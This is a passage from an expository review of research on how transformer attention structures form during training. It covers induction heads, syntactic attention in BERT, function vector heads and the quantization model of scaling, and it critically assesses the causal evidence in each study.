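| Uniform guessing | Two symbols, equally likely | 50% |
| Single-token counts | B makes up 7 of the 12 symbols | 58% |
| Pair counts | B followed all 4 earlier As, so (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) | 83% |

The last calculation adds one to the count for each symbol, because seeing B follow A four times out of four doesn't prove that it always does. This gives the best possible estimate when all probabilities are equally likely beforehand. It also naturally generalises the induction head, which here has to attend to every symbol that followed an earlier A and combine the results. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head.

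The model went through the three strategies in order. It began with nearly uniform predictions, and its loss soon fell to the level that single-token counts would give. The loss improved only slightly for a long time, then dropped quickly almost to the best possible level. Edelman and colleagues compared the model's predictions with each strategy throughout training and found that they changed from single-token counts to pair counts when the loss dropped. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second attended to symbols that had followed earlier copies of the current one. A one-layer model never made the final change to pair counts.

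Learning also happened in stages, and more of them, when the next symbol depended on the previous two. A model with three heads per layer first guessed uniformly, then used counts of single symbols, then of pairs, and finally of three symbols in a row. Models with one head per layer could not get beyond pair counts.

Single-token counting lowers the loss early on, but it may also delay the better solution. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which single-token counts were useless, the models learned pair counts much faster and had no long plateau. They were faster even when tested on the original chains. This suggests that a partial solution can help cause a plateau. The comparison is not perfectly clean, however. With two symbols, if both are equally common in the long run, the probability of switching from A to B must equal that of switching from B to A, so the model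 has one number to estimate instead of two.

A simplified version of the model shows how the delay could arise. After one training step, its second layer had begun to match each symbol with itself, as the final solution requires. Its first layer still mostly favoured the current position, which gives no useful information about predecessors. The first layer began to favour the previous position only at the second step, because doing so isn't useful until the second layer has started to match symbols. If the second layer changes slowly, the model treats all earlier symbols alike in the meantime, which amounts to single-token counting. Edelman and colleagues believe something similar happens in the full transformer, though the evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear there.

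*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that these models trained on an unlimited supply of new chains. They could not memorise a fixed set of chains, so the experiment doesn't show how memorisation would affect the sequence of strategies.

### What has held up since 2025

Induction heads form abruptly in a wide range of language models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* confirms this in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size did not significantly affect the timing, which depended on batch size and context length. The prefix-matching score rose before the model could reliably repeat random sequences.

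The same experiments show that the heads form in response to repetition in the data. They did not form when the model processed 16 tokens or fewer at a time, which leaves little room for a pair of tokens to recur. In artificial text with controlled repetition, whether they formed also depended on how reliably B followed the second A after an earlier "A B". If B followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often A recurred. When A recurred at one position in ten, they formed if B followed at least 30% of the time.

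Evidence from larger training runs is consistent with early formation, but the timing is less precise. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. About two thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit were identifiable within the first 0.3–2% of training, although many other early induction heads later disappeared. The circuit was already present in OLMoE's first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so it may have formed much earlier.

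Xu also found that induction heads and attention sinks form separately. Attention sinks are heads that put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. In OLMo and OLMoE, attention sinks became common only after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as induction heads needed. A model's attention can therefore undergo more than one large reorganisation.

The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning has held up less well. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model while removing much of its incentive to copy. They left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair that had already appeared in the text. In the Dursley example, the model would still read the second "Dursley" but would learn nothing from predicting it. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training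 tokens.

The method, called HAPAX, greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model predicted repeated random tokens correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A third model, for which Şahin and colleagues excluded the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so losing training signal in general did not cause the drop. The HAPAX model developed fewer and weaker induction heads and had no phase change.

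The HAPAX model could still learn from examples in its context when the answer was not there to copy. In one task, the model reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" and should answer "Cairo". Across 34 such tasks, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some prompts happened to include the right answer among the examples, so the ordinary model could copy it. On the remaining prompts, the HAPAX model scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at similar points in training.

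Şahin and colleagues also recomputed the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Over all texts, it improved suddenly in the ordinary model and appeared to worsen in the HAPAX model. When they used only texts in which neither token could be predicted by copying a repeated pair, the ordinary model had no sudden improvement either, and the models did not differ statistically significantly. So the score that Olsson and colleagues used mainly measures copying. Olsson and colleagues may still be right, based on their ablations, that induction heads produce this score in small models, but the score is weak evidence about other kinds of in-context learning. Those may depend more on other heads, such as function vector heads, which represent the task that the examples demonstrate.

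The HAPAX model still copied to some extent, so weak induction heads might have been enough to support its other abilities. A stricter version also excluded tokens that completed a pair similar to an earlier one. This reduced copying of random sequences by 89% relative to the ordinary model, compared with 66% for standard HAPAX. With copyable answers removed from the prompts, the stricter model and the ordinary one differed significantly on 26 tasks, and the stricter model did better on 16 of them. If learning from examples depended heavily on induction heads, the stricter model should have done worse.

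## Does the new attention structure cause the new behaviour?

Şahin and colleagues' HAPAX model had fewer and weaker induction heads than an ordinary model, yet it learned from examples about as well. An ability can therefore develop even when the attention structure that normally develops with it is weaker. Researchers have looked for similar cases in grammar, in how closely models match human readers, and in few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

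### Syntactic attention in BERT

Linguists often describe a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on, its parent. "The wren builds ugly nests" has four such links:

| Word | Parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | wren | article |
| wren | builds | subject |
| ugly | nests | adjective |
| nests | builds | object |

Some attention heads in BERT specialise in one kind of grammatical link, such as connecting adjectives with their nouns or objects with their verbs. BERT uses the text on both sides of a hidden token, so its heads can attend forwards as well as backwards. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this specialisation syntactic attention structure and test whether BERT's grammatical ability depends on it.

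To score the structure, they found the word that each head connected most strongly to a given word, counting attention in either direction, and treated it as that head's guess at the word's parent. For each relation, they chose the head that guessed right most often. The score is the share of all words whose parent the chosen head guesses correctly. If the chosen heads are right about three of the four links above, the score is 75%. They computed it on 1,000 newspaper documents with known links. A high score means grammatical links are visible in the attention patterns, but the model might not use them.

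Chen and colleagues measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50% on average. BERT doesn't assign a probability to a sentence directly, so they hid each token in turn and added up the log probabilities the model gave to the hidden tokens.

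Chen and colleagues trained BERT with three seeds. In every run the loss dropped steeply at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps, well after the learning rate had finished warming up. The parse score jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise quickly a little later, while the loss was still falling. Both jumps remained when they replaced the right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, such as the amount of attention on the correct word.

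### Penalising the structure during training

The structure came first, but a third change could have produced both. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of grammatically linked words. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight that any head gives from the first word to the second, plus the largest in the other direction. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. Even at λ = 0.001, the value used for brief suppression, the penalty can be large relative to the loss. γ can be as high as 2, so a text with 400 linked pairs could add up to 0.8 to a loss of about 2.

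After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were as follows. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned each model.

| Training | Ordinary loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

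When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither the parse score nor the grammar score clearly jumped. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention structure is necessary for grammatical abilities. This claim is too strong for the average grammar score, since the suppressed models kept about 70% of the normal models' advantage over guessing. The 7-point drop in that score is only about twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain. Chen and colleagues also note that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities.

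Suppression also raised the ordinary loss, so the models might have done worse on grammar only because they were worse at everything. This is less likely because the promoted models had even higher loss but matched the normal models' BLiMP accuracy.

Rewarding the attention structure made its jump happen earlier and lowered the loss early in training, but had not improved grammar by step 100,000. This isn't a clean test of supplying the structure early, because the reward stayed on throughout and kept favouring attention to grammatical neighbours even where other words would have been more informative. The biography experiment, by contrast, used attention patterns from a model that had developed them for the same task.

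### A competing strategy

Under constant suppression, the loss began to fall quickly at about step 6,000, much earlier than in normal training. The model seemed to have found another way to predict hidden words. When Chen and colleagues tested it on excerpts of different lengths, its predictions improved first on long excerpts and only later on short ones. They take this as a sign that the model was using the wider topic of the text in place of local grammar.

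This led them to try suppressing the structure only briefly. When they removed the penalty at step 3,000, the structure formed sooner and its jump was larger than in normal training. The loss at step 100,000 was also slightly lower, by 0.02. They had picked 3,000 steps from several options because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, so this advantage may be partly luck. It was no longer significant after longer training.

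If the penalty continued until the model had learned the alternative strategy, the parse score never made its usual jump, even after the penalty ended. Ending the penalty during the transition, at around step 6,000, produced worse models than ending it earlier or later. A model may therefore fail to form a structure it would normally learn because it learned something else first. Similarly, single-token counting may have delayed pair counting in Edelman and colleagues' Markov chain task.

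### Why a stronger structure did not mean better grammar

Chen and colleagues also examined 25 fully trained BERT models that differ only in their seeds. They found no significant correlation between the models' parse scores and either their BLiMP accuracy or their loss, though one might expect models with higher parse scores to do better on BLiMP if grammar depends on syntactic attention.

This can be true even if the structure matters. The penalty experiment compares models that have the structure with models that have almost none of it, while the 25 finished models all have it, in slightly different amounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grammar requires a parse score of at least 30% and that all 25 models score between 40% and 50%. Their BLiMP scores would then differ for other reasons, but forcing the parse score down to 10% would still harm grammar. The runs with promoted structure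 give some support to the idea of a threshold, because grammar began its fast rise in them before the parse score had levelled off.

A second possibility is that the penalty worked through something other than the measured structure. It changes attention between all linked words, which are often close together, and the model may use that attention for more than grammar. Chen and colleagues accept that the true cause could be a closely related structure. They point out that even when they shifted the timing, grammar improved after the parse score did, which supports a link with something that changes with the score. The score is a poor guide to which of two finished models is better at grammar.

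### When predictions stop resembling human reading

A new attention structure could also make a model worse at something. People take longer to read words they don't expect, so a model's loss on a word, called surprisal in this research, helps to predict reading times. To measure how much it helps, researchers predict reading times from word length and frequency, then add surprisal and see how much the fit improves.

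In many language models this improvement grows early in training, peaks, and then shrinks or stays flat while the loss keeps falling. Earlier research put the peak at about 2 billion training tokens in Pythia models of all sizes. One proposed reason for the decline is that models become better than people at predicting rare words.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected that the 2-billion-token figure was a coincidence and that the real turning point was the sudden appearance of specialised attention heads. They trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which shifted the phase change to different token counts. They dated the phase change to the first checkpoint at which either the parse score or the prefix-matching score for induction heads passed a threshold. The peak in fit moved with the phase change across three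 orders of magnitude in training tokens. This held for three of four collections of reading times, but not for MECO, an eye-tracking collection with known errors.

A model without attention layers showed no decline, but models with one attention layer did. These models can't form the usual two-layer induction circuit, so induction heads can't be the only cause.

Aoyama and Wilcox then tested whether particular heads were responsible. They switched off one head at a time, keeping the other heads' attention patterns fixed, and checked whether the fit to reading times improved. The results looked promising in one case, Pythia 70M at 2 billion tokens, where removing heads with high prefix-matching scores tended to improve the fit on one collection, with a correlation of 0.7 across the model's 48 heads.

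The pattern did not generalise. Of 200 such correlations, covering five models, five checkpoints, four collections and two kinds of head, most were not significant, and the direction varied. In the Pythia models, removing induction heads tended to improve the fit and removing syntactic heads tended to worsen it, while the GPT-2 models generally showed the opposite.

They also report that no correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.7. With 48 heads, the probability of such a correlation arising by chance is less than one in a million under the standard test, so it would remain significant after correcting for 200 tests. The change of direction between models is a better reason to doubt that the same heads cause the decline in every model.

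### Training with less specialised attention

Even if individual heads do not cause the new behaviour, the phase change might still alter what the model learns afterwards. To test this, Aoyama and Wilcox trained two-layer GPT-2 models for 10 billion tokens with one of two penalties. The first was Chen and colleagues' penalty on attention between grammatically linked words. The second penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, which they measured on repeated sequences of random tokens.

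Both penalties worked as intended. The syntactic penalty reduced the parse score to nearly zero by the end of training and lowered BLiMP accuracy, which fell further under the stronger version. This repeats the central BERT result in a left-to-right language model and makes that result more believable. The copying penalty kept prefix-matching scores near zero and reduced the benefit of a longer context.

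Models with the syntactic penalty generally ended up fitting human reading times better than the normal model. On Natural Stories, a collection of reading times from people who revealed a text word by word at their own pace, the normal model's fit declined after the phase change. The fit levelled off with the weaker syntactic penalty and kept improving with the stronger one. The copying penalty had mixed effects, and on MECO it made the final fit worse at both strengths.

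Aoyama and Wilcox call their results "somewhat inconclusive" about what in the phase change causes the decline. The results of the head-level tests were inconsistent, and many of the penalised models still showed some decline. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that the penalties may not have suppressed the whole phase change, and that parts of it, such as the memorisation of rare words, could have developed anyway. They may be right, but this explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any remaining decline could be attributed to incomplete suppression.

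A simpler explanation for the benefit is that almost any handicap might move a model back towards the peak, because after the peak, models with a lower loss fit reading times less well. The copying penalty is evidence somewhat against this, since it was also a handicap but didn't help consistently. A penalty on attention between random pairs of words would be a better control.

### Two measures of in-context learning

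Researchers disagree about induction heads partly because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues meant the drop in loss between an early and a late position in a text. Most other researchers mean few-shot learning, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after examples of other countries and their capitals, and they measure it by accuracy.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses both measures to compare induction heads with function vector heads. Function vector heads produce a compact representation of a task, called a function vector, when the prompt contains examples of the task. Adding this vector to a model's computation can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no examples.

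They identified function vector heads as follows:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, giving for instance "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:", so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1.
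4. Record how much the probability of "Cairo" rises. If it goes from 5% to 12%, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt.

The study covers seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. In seven of the 12 models, none of the top 2% of induction heads were also among the top 2% of function vector heads. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. Even so, the two properties are related. In most of the models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function vector score.

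### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model by replacing their outputs with averages. They then measured few-shot accuracy, with ten examples in each prompt, on 19 tasks they had not used to find the function vector heads. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. But removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing heads at random.

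Because some heads score highly on both measures, they repeated the test, sparing the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

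On the loss-based measure, by contrast, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. This fits Şahin and colleagues' finding that the loss-based measure mainly reflects copying.

The comparison favours function vector heads in one respect. It measures how much heads matter to few-shot answers, and Yin and Steinhardt chose function vector heads for their effect on correct answers in few-shot prompts. They chose induction heads for their attention to repeated random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing guards against heads that help only with particular tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

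In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova reached a different conclusion using two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing a small share of induction heads reduced performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks by up to about 32%, to near chance. On language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of examples. Yin and Steinhardt think that such results partly reflect heads that do both jobs. The choice of tasks may matter too, since induction heads are more useful for an abstract pattern of repeated symbols than for a question about capitals.

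### Heads that change function during training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model to find out when each kind of head appeared. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around when the induction heads appeared, then improved gradually for the rest of training.

So function vector heads seem to have formed too late to start the improvement, even if the finished model depends on them. The dates are rough because there are only eight checkpoints, and weak function vectors may have existed earlier, but a gap of 15,000 steps is large.

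Many function vector heads began as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were about as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads, but then fell while their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction.

They offer two explanations. Induction might be a stepping stone that makes the more complex function vector mechanism easier to learn. Alternatively, function vector heads might perform several functions at once, so that their attention becomes less purely inductive over time. They prefer the first explanation, partly because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of harm. But some function vector heads never had a high induction score, so not all of them need to pass through that stage.

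To test the stepping-stone idea, researchers could suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form. The HAPAX experiment came close to this test, and it suggests that few-shot learning, at least, doesn't need strong induction heads.

### Extra practice at copying

If induction heads are a useful early step, giving a model more practice at copying might improve its few-shot learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Before some of the ordinary texts, they inserted a sequence of 20 random tokens twice in a row. They did this for half of the texts at the start of training and steadily reduced the share to zero by the end. The total computation was the same as for models trained only on ordinary text.

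The extra practice did not reliably improve performance. On standard benchmarks, the models scored about the same with or without it. On 19 simple few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word, results were similar at the two smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on ordinary text was clearly better.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and, separately, the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in the average score on the 19 tasks.

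| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With copying practice: induction heads removed | With copying practice: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

They conclude that the extra copying practice made induction heads more visible but less necessary, perhaps because several heads learned to do the same job. The results support this only in part. At 0.5 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered the score by 14.1 points more than removing random heads did in the model with copying practice, and by 10.4 points more in the model without it. Removing random heads can improve a score by 17%, so small differences at that model size are weak evidence.

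The experiment is also a weak test of supplying induction heads early. Sabry and Belz measured the heads only at the end of training, so they can't say whether the heads formed sooner. Among the largest models, the version trained only on ordinary text had the strongest induction heads. The inserted sequences also replaced some ordinary text, and every model trained on them predicted ordinary text worse.

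### The causal claims compared

| Case | Coincidence in time | Effect of removal or suppression | Effect of early supply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic attention and grammar | Structure jumps first, grammar soon after | Suppression during training lowers BLiMP accuracy from 74% to 67% | Promotion throughout training gives no lasting gain in grammar | Probably a cause, but not the only route to grammar |
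| Specialised attention and the declining fit to reading times | Close in three of four collections | No consistent effect from single heads; syntactic suppression often reduces the decline | Not tested | Plausible but unproven |
| Induction heads and few-shot accuracy | Both appear early in Pythia | Little effect in models above 1 billion parameters if function vector heads remain | Copying practice gives no reliable gain | Probably not the main mechanism in larger finished models; may help early on |
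| Function vector heads and few-shot accuracy | Heads appear well after accuracy starts to rise | Large drop, especially in larger models | Not tested during training | Important in finished models, but probably not what starts the improvement |

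## Why does the overall loss fall smoothly if abilities arrive suddenly?

The formation of induction heads makes a visible bump in the overall loss, but learning most other abilities does not, and a language model's loss usually falls smoothly. Sudden learning can still produce a smooth curve if the model learns many things at different times.

Suppose a model has to learn 1,000 skills, each of which matters for a different 0.1% of tokens. The loss on those tokens is 5 nats until the model learns the skill and 1 nat afterward, so each skill lowers the overall loss by 0.1% of 4 nats, or 0.004 nats. If the model learns one skill every 100 steps, the overall loss falls from 5 to 1 over 100,000 steps in a thousand tiny drops, which look like a straight line on a graph. To see one of the drops, a researcher would have to plot the loss on only the tokens that skill affects. The drop from induction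 heads is easier to see in the overall loss because they improve predictions wherever a text repeats itself, which affects many tokens.

### The quantization hypothesis

Real loss curves fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain this shape by assuming that some skills are useful much more often than others. Their quantization hypothesis has three parts:

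- What a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a simple algorithm, and a model either has it or lacks it.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies with which the quanta are useful follow a power law.

In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum. The share of tokens that depend on the k-th most common quantum is

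p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes all the shares add up to one. If having the right quantum lowers the loss on a token from b to a, a model with the first n quanta has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α × ζ(α+1))

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose quantum the model still lacks. Michaud and colleagues also suggest that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum may be proportional to 1/p_k, so a quantum half as common would take twice as many steps. If so, the loss minus a falls in proportion to S^(−α/(α+1)), where S is the number of steps.

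Here is an example with α = 1, b = 5 and a = 1, in which the model learns the first quantum at step 100:

| Step | Quanta learned | Tokens whose quantum is missing | Overall loss | Drop from the latest quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 39% | 2.57 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.8% | 1.23 | 0.024 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.6% | 1.02 | 0.0002 |

The drops would start out obvious and become too small to see by the hundredth. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 for the Pythia models, excluding the largest because it did not fit the trend. With that value, even the most common quantum would matter for only about 8% of tokens.

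"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tests the idea that a smooth overall loss can be the average of many sudden drops. It uses an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asks whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 is odd or even, and extra bits show which subtask applies. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average fell smoothly. The network had a single hidden layer and no attention, so learning on this kind of task can be abrupt even when there is no attention pattern to learn.

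The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of fully trained Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one size. For most, it improved at several sizes, which they interpret as several quanta contributing to the same prediction. But we would also expect gradual improvement if there were no quanta, and they say their riskiest step was probably assuming that everything is discrete.

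Other theories relax this assumption. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses a model to suggest that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel instead of one after another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps, which is a problem for using it to explain learning over time.

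### Drops hidden in a smooth curve

If the overall loss hides many sudden improvements, we should be able to find some of them without knowing in advance which skills to look for. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for this called POLCA. It estimates how much each token's loss changed because the weights moved in a particular direction, then groups tokens whose curves for that direction have a similar shape.

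They first trained a three-layer transformer to add two three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, but not the cases where the model has to carry a one, which made up at most about half of any group. With POLCA, they made up 97% of one group. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found grammatical groups, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Their loss along one direction changed suddenly, while their ordinary loss changed smoothly.

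This supports the averaging argument only indirectly. When the loss drops suddenly along one direction, movement along other directions can offset the change, so the model's predictions may have improved gradually. Kangaslahti and colleagues also discarded the tokens whose loss rose along a given direction, which made the remaining tokens more likely to look like learning. In the Wikipedia model, they discarded more than half the tokens on average.

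### One prompt, fifty training runs

Baherwani and colleagues avoided averages by following the model's answer to a single prompt. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and ten training runs of each size. Their four tasks were:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Copying | Read a string, then the same string without its last token, and supply that token |
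| In-context repetition | Complete "atten" with "tion" when the word has already appeared |
| Pattern completion | Give the next number in a numbered list |
| Indirect object identification | Name Mary, not John, as the person to whom John gives something |

By their definition, a run has acquired an ability if the right token is the model's most likely answer at the final checkpoint. The point of emergence is the first step at which the right token is the most likely answer. They estimated this step as the midpoint between the first checkpoint with the right answer and the one before it, because checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

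The same ability appeared at very different times in runs of the same model size. Some of the smaller models never learned copying, but all ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Even small models learned in-context repetition fairly early, whereas models of around 124 million parameters often still couldn't identify the indirect object at the end of training.

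Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. A thousand steps of Pythia training cover about 2 billion tokens, so a lot of learning could happen between checkpoints even when the jump looks abrupt.

Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to save computation instead of testing every checkpoint. The search repeatedly halves the stretch of training in which the ability could have appeared. This works only if a model keeps giving the right answer once it has found it. They report that this was true of their models, but it is not true of every ability. The Pythia 160M model described at the start got worse at choosing between two people before it recovered. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) also found that performance on a suite of tests went back and forth during pretraining, though it was stable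 on ten common datasets.

It is also unclear how much of the variation comes from the initial weights. Nine of the ten runs at each size come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), where the seed changed both the initial weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into batches. Two runs can therefore differ because one happened to see useful examples earlier. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences to initialization, but the two causes can't be separated in these runs.

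### Moving attention patterns back in time

Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether the new answers depended on new attention patterns, using checkpoint attention patching. The procedure for each prompt was:

1. Take the first checkpoint that answers correctly and the checkpoint just before it.
2. Run the later checkpoint on the prompt and record the attention pattern of every head.
3. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt with one head's pattern replaced by the recorded one, and measure how much the right answer gains in probability. Repeat this for every head.
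4. Discard heads that were turning into attention sinks, meaning that their attention to the first token had increased at every position.
5. Choose the 16 remaining heads with the largest effect and replace all their patterns together.

Replacing the 16 patterns recovered most of the jump in probability, according to plots from Baherwani and colleagues, who give no overall percentage. Replacing fewer patterns recovered less, so no single head was responsible for the jump. In the copying task, one influential head had changed from nearly uniform attention to attending to the previous token, and another had begun to attend to the token to be copied.

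For these prompts, then, the earlier checkpoint mostly lacked the right attention patterns, and its other components could already use them. Zucchet and colleagues' patching experiment supported a similar conclusion, but in small models trained on invented biographies. The new result comes from models trained on ordinary text and is more direct evidence than a coincidence in timing.

Copying attention weights from the later checkpoint into the earlier one doesn't show that attention held the model back for the whole period before the jump. The two checkpoints are adjacent, so the rest of the earlier model had already been trained for nearly as long as the later one. A useful comparison would be to copy only the feed-forward weights.

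The way Baherwani and colleagues chose heads also favours a positive result. They picked the 16 heads because replacing the heads' patterns raised the probability of the right answer, and then measured the joint effect on the same prompt. Sixteen heads is a third of the 48 in Pythia 70M. Choosing the heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another would be more convincing.

An attention pattern taken from the later model can itself contain the answer. In the task with John and Mary, one of the heads examined gave a lot of weight to "John" before the jump and most of its weight to "Mary" afterwards. If that head copies whatever name it attends to, putting its later pattern into the earlier model supplies the correct name. In that case, the experiment shows that the earlier model could copy a name from the right place, but not how the later model learned to find that place.

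Baherwani and colleagues discuss another drawback of single prompts. Different prompts for the same task showed jumps at different times, so the average over many prompts would rise more gradually than any one of them. They suggest that a model may learn how to carry out a task separately from learning when to apply it. Different examples of an ability can also depend on partly different heads, even in one model. The researchers compared the 16 most influential heads for pairs of copying prompts in seven of the 410-million-parameter runs. The two sets shared six heads on average, far more than chance would give, but the overlap ranged from ten heads in one run to two in another, where it was barely above chance.

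### Learning one row at a time

To study how the difficulty of an attention pattern affects learning, Baherwani and colleagues used the parity task described earlier, for which the ideal pattern is known. In matrix form, the task is

output = A x modulo 2

where x is the string of input bits and A is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones that the model never sees. Each row of A determines one output bit. For example, if a row is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) and the input is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), the row selects the second, fifth and sixth bits. Their sum is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the output bit is 0.

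Each drop in the loss comes from learning one row, so each row counts as one skill in the averaging argument, and 16 skills are too few for averaging to hide the drops. The order and times at which the rows were learned varied between seeds.

Abilities sometimes arrive in a consistent order rather than a random one. In the small algebra problems of *In-Context Algebra* (2025), models went through the same stages in the same order across seeds. They first learned to predict punctuation-like symbols, later to copy facts from the prompt, and finally to solve some problems that require combining facts. Some of these skills may build on earlier ones, whereas no row of the matrix depends on another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the quantization hypothesis usually treats skills as independent and leaves such dependencies largely unexplored.

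The number of input bits each row selected had a large effect on learning. With 8 input bits, the model could learn any kind of row. With 16, rows that selected about half of the bits were the hardest to learn. With 32, the model learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each row selected a single bit or all of them.

Part of the reason may be the number of possible patterns. There are 560 ways to select 3 bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to select 8, but only one way to select all 16, which uniform attention already covers. For 16 bits out of 32, there are about 600 million.

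Models with more heads learned the task more easily. When Baherwani and colleagues kept the model's total width at 128 and divided it among different numbers of heads, even a model with 128 one-dimensional heads learned the task quickly. They think each head can learn the pattern separately, so having more heads makes it more likely that one of them will. Adding layers did not help and sometimes made the task much harder to learn. Models with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it within 10,000 steps.

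An MLP-Mixer learned the task about ten times as fast as a transformer. This architecture has no attention heads and combines positions using learned weights that stay the same for every input. Fixed weights suit a task in which the relevant positions never change, but in ordinary text a name can appear anywhere. The MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer on a second task, which required the model to apply the same local rule at every position. Its speed on the first task shows that the plateau depends partly on the architecture, but is little evidence of which architecture would be best for language.

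Baherwani and colleagues tested only simple abilities in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. They leave open whether more complex abilities in larger models depend on attention patterns in the same way.

### Can the choice of metric create a jump?

Some sudden improvements may come from how researchers score answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about comparisons between models of different sizes, but it applies equally to checkpoints of one model.

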